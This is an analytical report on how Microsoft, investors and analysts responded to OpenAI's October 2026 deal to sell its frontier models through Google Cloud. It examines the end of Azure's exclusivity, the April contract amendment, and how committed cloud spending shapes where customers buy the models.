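# How Microsoft, investors and analysts responded to OpenAI's October 2026 deal with Google Cloud

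## The deal and how OpenAI came to be sold on three clouds

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google Cloud, which rents out computers and software to businesses, announced on 21 October 2026 that Google Cloud would start selling OpenAI's frontier models. Frontier models are among the most capable AI models available at a given time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure already sold OpenAI's frontier models, so the deal made them available on all three of the largest US clouds, which the industry calls hyperscalers.

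Much of the interest in the deal concerns Microsoft, which was not a party to it. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and from 2019 OpenAI ran almost entirely on Azure, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just signed a surprise deal with Google*. Until April 2026 Microsoft also had exclusivity, meaning it was the only cloud company allowed to sell access to OpenAI's models. Whether losing exclusivity leaves Azure worse off depends partly on how much of OpenAI's range the other two clouds can offer, and in October 2026 they could offer less of it than the headlines suggested.

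### The announcement

OpenAI promised to bring its frontier models and its coding agent, Codex, to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models from Google and other companies. The terms appear in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), which reposts most of the announcement. Customers choose a model in Model Garden and pay through Google Cloud Marketplace, where Google bills for other companies' products. They can use money they have already promised to spend with Google. OpenAI also said its models would come "soon" to two Google products, the Antigravity programming environment and the Gemini Agent.

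Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said the partnership would help put OpenAI's best models and Codex "where customers are already building". Thomas Kurian, chief executive of Google Cloud, said Google wanted to give customers a broad selection "so they can choose the right model for any given job", with lower costs as one of the benefits. Brockman wants OpenAI to reach companies that have already chosen Google, and Kurian wants to keep those companies as customers even if they prefer GPT to Gemini, Google's own family of models.

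Google named three models, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), which compares the two companies' posts. GPT-6 Astra is for the most demanding work, GPT-6.1 Sol is described by Google as nearly as intelligent at a lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna is a fast, cheap model for everyday jobs. Model Garden already carried gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The deal adds closed models, which customers can use only through OpenAI or a company that has a contract with it.

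Google heavily promoted the resulting range of models. Morange wrote in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* that Google Cloud was now the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed models: Gemini, GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The claim depends on Gemini, since AWS and Azure also sell GPT and Claude.

Digital Matters found that neither company's post gave prices, listed regions or identified who operates the serving systems from day to day. Google said that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure and that it will not use customers' prompts and outputs to train foundation models.

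### What customers could use

Google opened the service as a private preview for selected business customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that customers needed an invitation and could use the models for development and internal testing but not in production. A bank, for example, could try GPT-6 Astra on sample documents but could not yet use it in a service for its clients.

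Within those limits, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that customers could build applications through Google Cloud's programming interfaces, and that developers could connect the Codex command-line tool and desktop program on their own machines so that Google processed the requests. Two security features were still only planned: zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers, and Confidential Compute, which protects data while the processor is working on it. Customers in regulated industries often ask for these features, and OpenAI had aimed part of its announcement at those industries, so the preview was probably least useful to some of the buyers OpenAI most wanted to reach.

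OpenAI planned to make the GPT-6 models generally available on Google Cloud, so that any customer could buy them and run a business on them, "in the coming weeks". There is no good evidence that this had happened by early December. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* have no entry for the models between 21 October and 23 November, almost five weeks after the announcement. The notes do list other companies' models in that period. xAI's Grok 4.7 became generally available on 27 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same day Meta's Muse models entered preview.

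The missing entry is fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that OpenAI's models were still in preview in late November. The notes also have no entry for a version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself and sells through Google, although Digital Matters reported that it became generally available on 22 October, so Google does sometimes leave out a launch. The status of OpenAI's models after late November is unconfirmed, and a launch between 24 November and early December is possible.

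AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 8 September that any customer could buy the model through Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, and use it in production. Six weeks later, Google's invited customers could only test the same model. Microsoft had begun more cautiously than AWS. Its post *GPT-6 Astra*, about the model's arrival on its Foundry platform, describes a limited access programme that was to widen to participating customers over the following days. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) was therefore right that OpenAI had contracts with all three providers, but premature about the model's availability on Google Cloud.

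### Selling models and renting computers

OpenAI was already a Google Cloud customer before October 2026, which makes it easy to confuse two separate arrangements.

In a compute deal, a lab rents a cloud company's computers to train or run its models, and the lab's users may never know whose computers they are using. OpenAI and Google made such a deal in 2025. TechEconomy's *Google Cloud Secures OpenAI as Customer in Unlikely Alliance* dates the final agreement to May. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* lists the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom among the places where OpenAI would run ChatGPT and its programming interface on Google's machines. Google Cloud customers still could not buy GPT from Google in autumn 2025.

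Under a distribution deal, a cloud company sells a lab's models to its own customers. The customer pays the cloud company, which passes on the lab's share. In the Reuters report *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*, Hu (2026) noted that cloud providers usually take a cut of such sales, but she gave no figure for this deal. Citing Anthropic's stock market filing, Hu also reported that 47% of the lab's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

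Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computing loosened in January 2025, according to The Decoder, but its sales exclusivity lasted about fifteen months longer. During those months, customers who wanted OpenAI's closed models from a hyperscaler had to use Azure, even while OpenAI itself was renting machines elsewhere.

Much of the appeal of a distribution deal comes from committed spending. This is the minimum a customer has promised to spend with a cloud provider over a contract, and the customer owes it whether or not it uses the services. Suppose a retailer has promised Google Cloud $30 million over three years but is on course to use only $26 million. If OpenAI's models count toward the promise, the retailer can spend the remaining $4 million on them without finding new money. Buying the same models from OpenAI directly, or through AWS or Azure, would add to its costs unless it had an unused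 commitment there too.

OpenAI (2026) had used the same approach in June, when it said that Oracle's cloud customers would be able to spend their existing credits on its models and Codex. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI usage also qualifies for Google's Flexible Savings Plans, which lower the price of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) in return for a monthly spending commitment. But a company with a large unused commitment to Azure has just as good a reason to keep buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft, so the October deal may change very little for it.

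### How exclusivity ended

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract to end OpenAI's exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft, and announced the amendment on 27 April 2026. Hu wrote loosely that the arrangement "expired in April", which suggests that a contract had reached its end date. Fried (2026) was more accurate in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, a report for Axios which described changes to the Microsoft partnership that opened the way to wider distribution.

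The April amendment needed Microsoft's agreement, so Microsoft could ask for something in return, and it kept part of what it had. It would have had nothing left to trade if its rights had simply run out. The April terms therefore weigh against reading the October deal as a defeat for Microsoft.

CNBC described the change as Microsoft losing its exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, according to a summary in *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026) by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Such a licence concerns the right to use OpenAI's technology, which is broader than the right to sell access to the models, but both descriptions refer to the same event in April.

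A day later, on 28 April, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) that customers could try OpenAI's latest models, Codex and a service for running AI agents. Sophia (2026) noted the timing in a Reuters report, *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock*. AWS and OpenAI must have prepared the service while Microsoft's exclusivity was still in force, because one day is too short to negotiate and build it. Google followed in October, also with a restricted preview.

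| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive position as OpenAI's supplier of computing loosens |
| May 2025 | OpenAI and Google finalise a compute deal |
| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft and OpenAI announce the amendment that ends exclusivity over sales |
| 28 April 2026 | AWS opens a limited preview of OpenAI's models and Codex |
| 8 September 2026 | AWS makes GPT-6 Astra generally available |
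| 21 October 2026 | OpenAI and Google Cloud announce their distribution deal; Google opens a private preview |

### Who responded

There are few direct reactions to the October deal. Mike Leone of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, whom Fried quoted on the day of the announcement, was the only independent analyst to comment by name in the main news reports. Leone thought the deal was significant for both companies, mainly because many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data. He saw it as a sign of Google's confidence in Gemini, which now has to win customers while OpenAI's models are "sitting right next to it". He also expected that once all the clouds have the top models, the advantage will go to whichever best handles a company's data, governance and costs. That last point clearly applies to Azure, but nothing Fried quoted from him mentions Microsoft.

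Among reporters, Hu saw the deal as part of a shift in which the hyperscalers become the main sales channels for frontier labs. *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁* (최, 2026), a Korean report from 25 October, similarly described competition as spreading from the models to the clouds that distribute and operate them. Fried cautioned that Amazon had been selling OpenAI's models for about six months by then, but neither company had said publicly how much extra business this had brought. There is therefore no published AWS figure on which to base estimates of what Microsoft could lose to Google.

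Pogorelec also quoted a customer, Yashodha Bhavnani of the file-storage company Box, who welcomed the combination of OpenAI's models with Google's security and compliance tools. Box plans to offer the models to its own customers through Google Cloud, so it has an interest in the deal's success. Most of the remaining comment comes from investor columns, which show their writers' opinions but are weaker evidence of what happened.

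Neither Hu nor Fried printed a comment from Microsoft. In its 21 October announcement, quoted by Digital Matters, OpenAI said that "Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner." Until April, Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's models had been exclusive.

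## What Microsoft has said and what it kept

Fried, Hu and 최 printed no comment from Microsoft on the October deal. None of the three reported that Microsoft declined to comment, so it may have spoken to another outlet, or the reporters may not have asked.

Microsoft had an obvious opportunity to discuss the deal a week later, on its 28 October earnings call. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) is mainly about how the company charges for Copilot, its AI assistant, while *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) focuses on Azure's growth. News reports leave out much of what executives say on a call, so a remark about Google Cloud may have gone unreported.

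The closest thing to a response from Microsoft is a remark its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made on the October call. He said he wanted a broad base of business customers, as opposed to "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". Millward took this as a swipe at cloud companies that depend on a handful of AI firms. Nadella was talking about renting out computers, so the remark is poor evidence of what he thinks about Google selling GPT.

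Microsoft's position therefore has to be inferred from the terms it agreed to in April and its executives' general statements about AI models.

### What the April amendment left Microsoft

Microsoft published the main terms of the amendment, and OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* has the same wording. Two of the terms concern revenue share, the fixed part of its sales that one company pays another under contract.

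| Subject | What the companies announced | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" | What "primary" requires of OpenAI |
| Launches | OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, with an exception; OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud | How long Azure's lead lasts |
| Licence | Microsoft can use OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively | What Microsoft may do with it in detail |
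| Revenue share paid by Microsoft | Ends | Whether Microsoft pays OpenAI in any other way |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | Continues through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap | The percentage, the cap and which sales count |
| Ownership | Microsoft remains a major shareholder | The size of its stake |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | Nothing | Whether OpenAI's earlier commitment still stands |

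OpenAI's commitment to buy Azure services, in the last row, may matter most. Creative Strategies' *Microsoft Redefines Scale*, an analysis of Microsoft's autumn 2025 results, put it at $250 billion. Neither company confirmed or withdrew that figure in April.

Microsoft's later results suggest that most of the commitment survived. On the 29 July earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the commercial backlog had reached $678 billion, up 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026). The backlog is revenue that business customers have contracted for and Microsoft has not yet earned. The total a year earlier must have been about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' part can only have grown to about $460 billion, which leaves at least about $215 billion for OpenAI.

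The same calculation with figures from the previous call, on 29 April, gives a minimum of about $230 billion at the end of March. The amendment came between the two dates. Both results are rough minimums, so the gap between them is imprecise, but there is no sign of a large cancellation.

OpenAI owes this money no matter where its customers buy its models, so the Google deal does not reduce the amount. The risk for Microsoft is that OpenAI becomes unable to pay. By these estimates, one customer accounts for about a third of the backlog, and Nadella's remark about "four customers" suggests he would prefer much less concentration.

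The title of primary cloud partner adds little to the purchase commitment, because it fits any arrangement in which Azure remains OpenAI's largest supplier, even by a small margin. W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in April that Microsoft would keep the title but that OpenAI's products would now be available "across all clouds". OpenAI used the title again on the day of the Google deal. OpenAI still uses Azure for more than running models. In July Nadella listed OpenAI among the customers renting machines built on Microsoft's Cobalt processors, and said ChatGPT was using Microsoft's Web IQ service to get information from the web.

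The licence lets Microsoft build OpenAI's technology into its own products, a right that a company reselling a model would not normally have. On Microsoft's 29 April call, two days after it announced the amendment, Nadella said the company was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their running costs (Microsoft, 2026). His examples were how Copilot searches a company's documents and how its Researcher agent adjusts its reasoning to the question. Hood said on the same call that the intellectual property Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "free to us for a long time", which helps its profit margins.

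None of that depends on Azure being the only place to buy GPT. But Microsoft has lost the assurance that nobody else can have the same rights. PPC Land's *microsoft and openai rewrite the deal what actually changed* points out that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other cloud providers. OpenAI's models are due to appear in two Google products, but there is no sign so far that Google has a licence as broad as Microsoft's.

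Microsoft also seems to have gained some certainty. According to Creative Strategies, the 2025 terms gave it exclusive access through 2032 or until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people at most kinds of work. The April statements say that the licence ends in 2032, without mentioning AGI, and that OpenAI's revenue share payments do not depend on its technological progress. A dispute about whether OpenAI had reached AGI would presumably no longer affect those payments. That protection may be very valuable given how quickly AI advanced in 2026.

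### Who gets paid when Google sells GPT

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could give Microsoft a small income from its rivals' sales. In a hypothetical example, a customer spends $100 on GPT through Google Cloud, Google keeps $20, and OpenAI receives $80. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 10% of all its revenue, Microsoft would get $8 from a sale that Azure had lost or could never have won.

Whether this happens depends on details the companies have not published. The April statements neither exclude sales through other clouds from the revenue share nor explicitly include them. Because the payments are capped, extra sales through Google increase the total only if OpenAI would otherwise fall short of the cap by the end of 2030. If OpenAI would reach the cap anyway, those sales only bring the payments forward.

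The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI is easier to value. On the published terms, Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models on Azure without sharing the revenue, whereas a cloud company with an ordinary distribution deal keeps only a cut. Microsoft could use the extra revenue to charge less than AWS or Google, or it could keep the money. Its claim to be the only seller of GPT is weaker, but it probably has the best terms of any seller.

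This also has a drawback for Microsoft. If OpenAI gets no revenue share from a sale on Azure, it has a financial reason to prefer that customers buy through AWS or Google, or from OpenAI directly. Exclusivity would have kept OpenAI from selling through AWS or Google, but the April amendment ended it and also strengthened OpenAI's incentive to steer customers away from Azure. The strength of that incentive depends on whether Microsoft pays OpenAI for model sales in some other way, which the companies have not said.

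As a shareholder, however, Microsoft benefits from anything that makes OpenAI more valuable. In 2025, Creative Strategies estimated Microsoft's stake at 27% and valued OpenAI's for-profit company at around $500 billion, which made the stake worth about $135 billion on paper. The percentage may have changed since. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $207 million on its OpenAI investments, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

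Even with its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft has reason to care where customers buy. If a company moves its GPT spending from Azure to Google, Microsoft loses the whole sale and owns perhaps a quarter of whatever OpenAI gains. Microsoft comes out ahead only when Google sells to customers who would not have bought from Azure, most likely companies with large unused commitments to Google Cloud.

### How much "first on Azure" is worth

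The right to launch OpenAI's products first is the only April term that offers Azure's customers something they cannot get from AWS or Google. Its exception is oddly worded: the right applies "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

Both companies' published wording joins the exception's two conditions with "and". Taken literally, this means both must hold before OpenAI can launch somewhere else first. If Microsoft wanted to offer a product but could not yet run it, OpenAI would have to wait. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrased the exception as covering cases where Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", so either reason would be enough. Her version makes more commercial sense, because OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to let a problem at Microsoft delay its launches everywhere. The contract itself may be clearer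 than the companies' summary of it.

The distinction could matter because Azure is short of computers. Hood said in April that Microsoft expected to "remain constrained at least through 2026", and in July that customer demand still exceeded supply. If "necessary capabilities" includes having enough computers, then on Foley's reading Azure could lose its priority because of a shortage. The shortage is irrelevant if the phrase covers only technical features.

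Neither company has said how long the lead lasts, and either an hour or six months would satisfy the wording. The launches since April are limited evidence of its length.

When AWS opened its preview on 28 April, customers could use GPT-5.4 immediately, while GPT-5.5 was "coming soon", according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The delay could reflect Azure getting the newer model first or AWS needing more time to prepare it. Axios gives no reason.

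The release of GPT-6 Astra was less encouraging for Microsoft, which began with a limited access programme, whereas AWS opened the model to all its customers. Azure may still have been first under the contract, if a limited release counts as shipping, but that would have been of little use to customers outside the programme who wanted to use the model in production.

Google's later preview of the same model is almost no evidence about Azure's rights, since Google had no distribution deal to announce before October. A better test of those rights will come when OpenAI releases a new model after all three clouds have their services running.

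Even a short lead might have some value because OpenAI replaces its models so quickly. AWS was offering GPT-5.4 in April, Microsoft was comparing its own work with GPT-5.6 by July, and GPT-6 Astra had arrived by early September. A month's head start would cover much of a model's time as OpenAI's newest. But a few days would hardly persuade a company to move its data to Azure, and the evidence since April fits a lead of days at least as well as a lead of weeks.

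### Nadella's case that models are substitutable

Microsoft's broader answer to losing exclusivity is that customers should not depend on any one lab's models. Nadella made this argument most fully on the 29 July call, almost three months before the Google deal, so it is relevant to the deal but was not a response to it.

Nadella was describing how Microsoft builds its own products. The company keeps the model separate from the product's memory, the customer's data and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages what it does. Microsoft can therefore replace the model without rebuilding the product. Nadella said this lowers costs and protects the business if a supplier fails, "because every model is substitutable".

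Karl Keirstead, a UBS analyst, asked how Microsoft would benefit from a move towards open and custom models when it had so much business with the frontier labs. Nadella replied that companies should use frontier models but keep their own knowledge outside them, so that any model is "swappable". He added that a company should not be subject to the refusals of a single model. Hood said that demand for Azure was growing whichever model customers chose, and that the same infrastructure could serve nearly all of them.

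If they are right, the October deal takes little from Microsoft. A company that has connected its documents, security rules and AI agents to Microsoft's software has a reason to stay regardless of who else sells GPT. Nadella said in July that 100,000 customers were using Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and that the number building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since January. The clothing company Levi Strauss, for example, was using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models there. Nadella also called Foundry's catalogue of over 11,000 models the broadest in the cloud, though Google makes the same claim for its own on different grounds.

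Copilot, the best example of the approach, was first built on OpenAI's models and now uses several labs' models. By the April call, Copilot's chat feature offered several models by default and could choose between them automatically. Other features used more than one model to produce a single answer. Most users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's separate assistant for programmers, also used multiple models.

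Nadella said on the October call that 90% of Copilot queries now go through "auto mode", which sends each task to the model that should give the best mix of quality, speed and cost, Millward reported. This gives Microsoft a good deal of power over its suppliers, because it can move work from one lab to another without users changing anything. The 90% figure does not show how much work Microsoft has moved away from OpenAI, since auto mode could still be sending most of it to GPT.

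Some of that work now goes to MAI, Microsoft's own family of models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was using MAI for some features in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) gave cost as the motive. Later that month, Nadella said a small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. He also said an MAI image model had cut processor costs for PowerPoint's image features by up to 84%.

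These savings are large if Microsoft's own figures hold up, and the company has good reason to pursue them, but they come mostly from narrow or routine jobs. Nadella pointed out that programmers using the MAI coding model still had access to "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic". A cheap model that can handle most spreadsheet requests can replace GPT only for those requests.

Five days before the Google deal, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* that the AI chief had gone further, telling staff about a model that beat OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. So far, the claim rests on an investor site's report of a manager's message to employees. If outside tests confirmed it, it would support Nadella's argument much more strongly than anything in Excel.

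Anthropic gives Microsoft another way to depend less on OpenAI. It supplies models for Copilot and Foundry. It has also promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers between November 2026 and May 2033, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June. Microsoft can therefore make money when customers choose Claude over GPT, though Anthropic has promised to spend far more with other suppliers.

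### Whether the argument is more than an excuse

Microsoft's claims warrant suspicion because the company benefits from persuading investors that GPT is interchangeable with other models. Nadella made his remark three months after Microsoft lost the exclusive right to sell GPT. When Microsoft was the only hyperscaler selling GPT, it had much less reason to tell customers that another model would do.

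The usual reply is that Copilot began to add other labs' models in 2025, well before the amendment. Microsoft's April call supports that order, though it gives no starting date. Nadella said that the number of Foundry customers using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in the first three months of 2026, when exclusivity was still in force. Copilot also already offered a choice of models two days after the amendment, and Microsoft could not have built that feature so quickly.

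Nadella's wish to rely less on others is older still, so he did not invent it to explain away the loss of exclusivity. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that in October 2025 he said Microsoft had to pay for its own research and model development "because in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us". He also said he was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated, which is close to what he said a year later about "four customers".

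The reply does not completely remove the suspicion. OpenAI had been free to rent more of its computing elsewhere since January 2025, so Microsoft had good reason to prepare for a looser relationship long before it lost its sales rights. Copilot's change of suppliers could have been defensive from the beginning. That would not make it a bad decision, and Microsoft could still have built products in which models are substitutable, even if it has a selfish reason for saying so.

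Nadella's two statements are also in some tension. If Microsoft's own models will set it apart from competitors, models are not fully interchangeable. He came close to conceding this on the April call, when he described an Excel feature that lets Copilot carry out a series of steps by itself. It "kind of didn't work until it started working", he said, "just because the model showed up." Microsoft already had the spreadsheet, the customers and their data, but the feature didn't work until there was a good enough model.

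## The view that Azure has lost a selling point

If Copilot's Excel feature had to wait for a better model, being the only hyperscaler with that model was an advantage. Azure had that advantage with GPT until April 2026. The case that Microsoft has lost something important rests on the benefits exclusivity brought Azure beyond model sales.

### What exclusivity did for Azure

In 2025, a company that kept its data and software on Google Cloud could buy access to GPT directly from OpenAI, which meant dealing with a new supplier. To buy it from a major cloud provider, the company had to open an Azure account.

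An Azure account could be worth much more to Microsoft than the GPT sales. Once a customer's lawyers had accepted Microsoft's terms and its engineers had connected some of its data to Azure, Microsoft could more easily sell it a database or security software as well. A Google customer that can buy GPT from Google has no need to open an Azure account, so Microsoft also loses the chance to make those later sales.

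Azure may even be at a disadvantage now, because Google sells Gemini, GPT and Claude, while Azure sells only GPT and Claude. A company that wants to test all three under one contract has a reason to open a Google Cloud account. Azure still has the right to launch OpenAI's products first, but a head start of unknown length is a much weaker selling point than being the only cloud with GPT.

Few people have argued in full that Azure has lost a selling point, and those who came closest mostly did so in April, when exclusivity ended. The Next Web's report on the AWS launch described Microsoft's work on its own models as preparation for a time when OpenAI's models would no longer be "Azure's defining advantage". The AI Report, a newsletter, stressed that OpenAI could now sell to Microsoft's biggest rivals.

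Fried and 최 responded to the October deal with milder versions of this view. Fried wrote on 21 October that Google might capture business that would otherwise go to rival clouds, but did not single out Azure. Four days later, 최 wrote that companies could now combine models, data systems and pricing without being tied to one cloud provider, and that marketplaces and spending commitments already directly affect which models companies choose.

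Keithen Drury's Motley Fool column of 21 October, the day of the deal, argues that Microsoft is losing ground in cloud computing. It is weaker support for the view that Azure has lost a selling point than its date suggests, because the column may not be a response to the deal, and a cloud company can lose ground for other reasons, such as a shortage of computers.

The timing also limits how much the October deal itself can have hurt Microsoft. From late April, Google customers who wanted GPT from a hyperscaler could get it from AWS instead of Azure, though at first only in a preview. By October, Azure was no longer the only hyperscaler offering GPT. It could still compete with AWS for Google's customers, but the Google deal makes both less likely to win them.

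### How committed spending favours Google

The argument is most convincing for companies that have promised Google more money than they are using. Their savings are easy to calculate.

In a hypothetical example, a company must pay Google Cloud at least $60 million a year but uses only $50 million of services. It wants to spend $8 million on OpenAI's models. If it buys them on Azure, it pays Google $60 million and Microsoft $8 million, or $68 million in total. If it buys them on Google Cloud, its use rises to $58 million, which is still below the minimum, so it pays only the $60 million it already owed.

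A company that already uses $65 million of Google's services has no unused commitment, so adding $8 million of models brings its total to $73 million wherever it buys them. The table also includes a case in between.

| Google services already used | Total bill if it buys the models on Azure | Total bill if it buys the models on Google Cloud | Saving from choosing Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $68 million | $60 million | $8 million |
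| $55 million | $68 million | $63 million | $5 million |
| $65 million | $73 million | $73 million | None |

The saving equals the unused commitment or the price of the models, whichever is smaller. Microsoft cannot offset this saving with an ordinary discount. Microsoft would have to give the models away to match Google for the first company. For the third company, a 1% discount would make Azure cheaper, which would be enough if the company had no other reason to prefer Google.

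Google's own gain is less obvious. It collects $60 million from the first company whether or not the company uses its commitment, but if the company buys OpenAI's models through Google, Google has to run them and pay OpenAI its share. In the short term, Google would make more money if the company let the commitment go unused.

Google probably benefits when the contract is up for renewal. A company that has been paying for $10 million of services it never used will presumably ask for a smaller commitment. If it has found a use for that money, it may commit to $60 million again, or even more. If it commits to more, its future spending on GPT is tied to Google before Microsoft can bid for it. But a company that cuts its commitment to match its needs no longer gets the models at no extra cost.

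How much this matters to Azure depends on how many of Google's customers fall short of their commitments. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's sales grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026. That growth may mean that many customers are using more than they planned, but it includes AI labs renting computers on a huge scale, so it is poor evidence about an ordinary retailer or bank.

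### How much of a purchase counts

The example assumes that every dollar a customer spends on OpenAI's models counts towards its commitment. This is supported by Google Cloud's general rule that 100% of spending on Marketplace services "may count toward Minimum Commitment obligations", apart from some exclusions.

Two of the exclusions could matter here. Spending does not count if the service runs outside Google Cloud. Google has said that OpenAI's models will run on its own dedicated infrastructure, so this exclusion should not apply. Spending through a reseller does not count either, unless the product's maker has joined Google's resale programme. A customer that buys its cloud services through a reseller would need to check whether OpenAI has joined.

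There may also be a limit on how much of a customer's Google Cloud commitment Marketplace purchases can cover. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that from 9 June 2025 Google would count the full price of qualifying software bought through "channel private offers", up to a 25% cap. These are individually negotiated deals made through Google's authorised sales partners. Channel Insider's *Google Cloud Marketplace Moves to Incentivize Partner Growth* gives the same figure. Neither report explains what the 25% is a share of, but the most natural reading is that these purchases can cover up to a quarter of the customer's commitment. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, also describes the use of commitments in the Marketplace as capped.

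If the cap is a quarter of the commitment and applies to OpenAI's models, the company in the example could count up to $15 million of Marketplace purchases. Its $8 million of models would fit under that cap, as long as it was not already buying much else there.

If $12 million of the $50 million the company already uses is other companies' software from the Marketplace, only $3 million of the OpenAI purchase would count. The company would use $58 million of services, but only $53 million would count toward its minimum, so it would owe another $7 million, for a total bill of $65 million. That is still $3 million less than buying the models on Azure, but most of the saving would be gone. Companies that already use the Marketplace heavily may therefore gain much less than the simple example suggests.

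Almost none of this could have affected Azure's sales in the weeks after the announcement, because Google barred production use during the preview and few companies would spend $8 million on internal tests. Customers can't act on the savings until Google offers the models for general use.

### What happened when AWS began selling GPT

AWS is the best available test of the argument because it had sold OpenAI's models for almost six months before Google announced its deal. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, presented the launch at an event in San Francisco on 28 April.

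According to Fried, Garman said at the time that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where they already had their applications and data. For example, a bank with years of records on AWS would rather use GPT there than send the records to Azure. Brockman made much the same argument for the Google deal.

Garman was selling the product, so his account needs some caution, but it is plausible. It also weakens the case that Microsoft lost much. If AWS's customers had long wanted GPT and were still waiting in April, exclusivity had not persuaded them to open Azure accounts, so Microsoft did not lose their business to AWS.

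OpenAI seems to have seen Microsoft's exclusive rights as a limit on its own sales. AllMind's *OpenAI memo says Microsoft partnership limited its ability to work* summarises a memo in which OpenAI complained that the partnership had limited its access to business customers on competing clouds. OpenAI also described demand from a new partnership with AWS as "frankly staggering". It wrote the memo before the April amendment, when Microsoft still had some exclusive rights.

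This is weak evidence about the size of the demand. AllMind's page is a brief summary on an investor site, and it gives no figure to support OpenAI's adjective. OpenAI also had an interest in making its new partner look important. But the complaint about limited access fits Garman's account, and together they suggest that many companies went without GPT or bought it directly from OpenAI when they could not get it from their own cloud provider.

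The memo also refers to a partnership that began before exclusivity ended. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, wrote on 27 April that in February AWS had become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform that companies use to build and manage teams of AI agents. As part of the partnership, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips.

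A gap in Microsoft's remaining rights probably allowed AWS to make this deal. According to AllMind, Microsoft kept exclusive rights over "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, which the service answers without remembering earlier ones. An agent that works on a task for hours has to keep track of what it has done, so a platform for agents could arguably fall outside those rights. Microsoft apparently had doubts about this. Directions on Microsoft reported that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action.

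Directions on Microsoft concluded that, with the April amendment, Microsoft seemed to be officially approving what was already happening. That is a reasonable description of the AWS partnership, but it goes too far for Google, whose earlier agreement with OpenAI covered only compute. The October deal therefore brought a real change for Google's customers.

Amazon has since added more of OpenAI's models and services to Bedrock. The expansion suggests the first months went well enough for both companies to continue, though they might have planned it from the start.

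Neither company had published a sales figure by the time of the Google deal, and even a large one would not show how much Azure had lost. If AWS announced that it had sold $2 billion of OpenAI's models, some of that money might have come from companies that left Azure, and only that part would be a loss to Microsoft's existing business. The rest might have come from companies that used to buy directly from OpenAI, had been using Claude, or had not bought a frontier model at all. Wheatley reported that Azure grew 48% in the quarter to September, so any customers who left had not stopped it growing quickly.

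### Which customers might leave Azure

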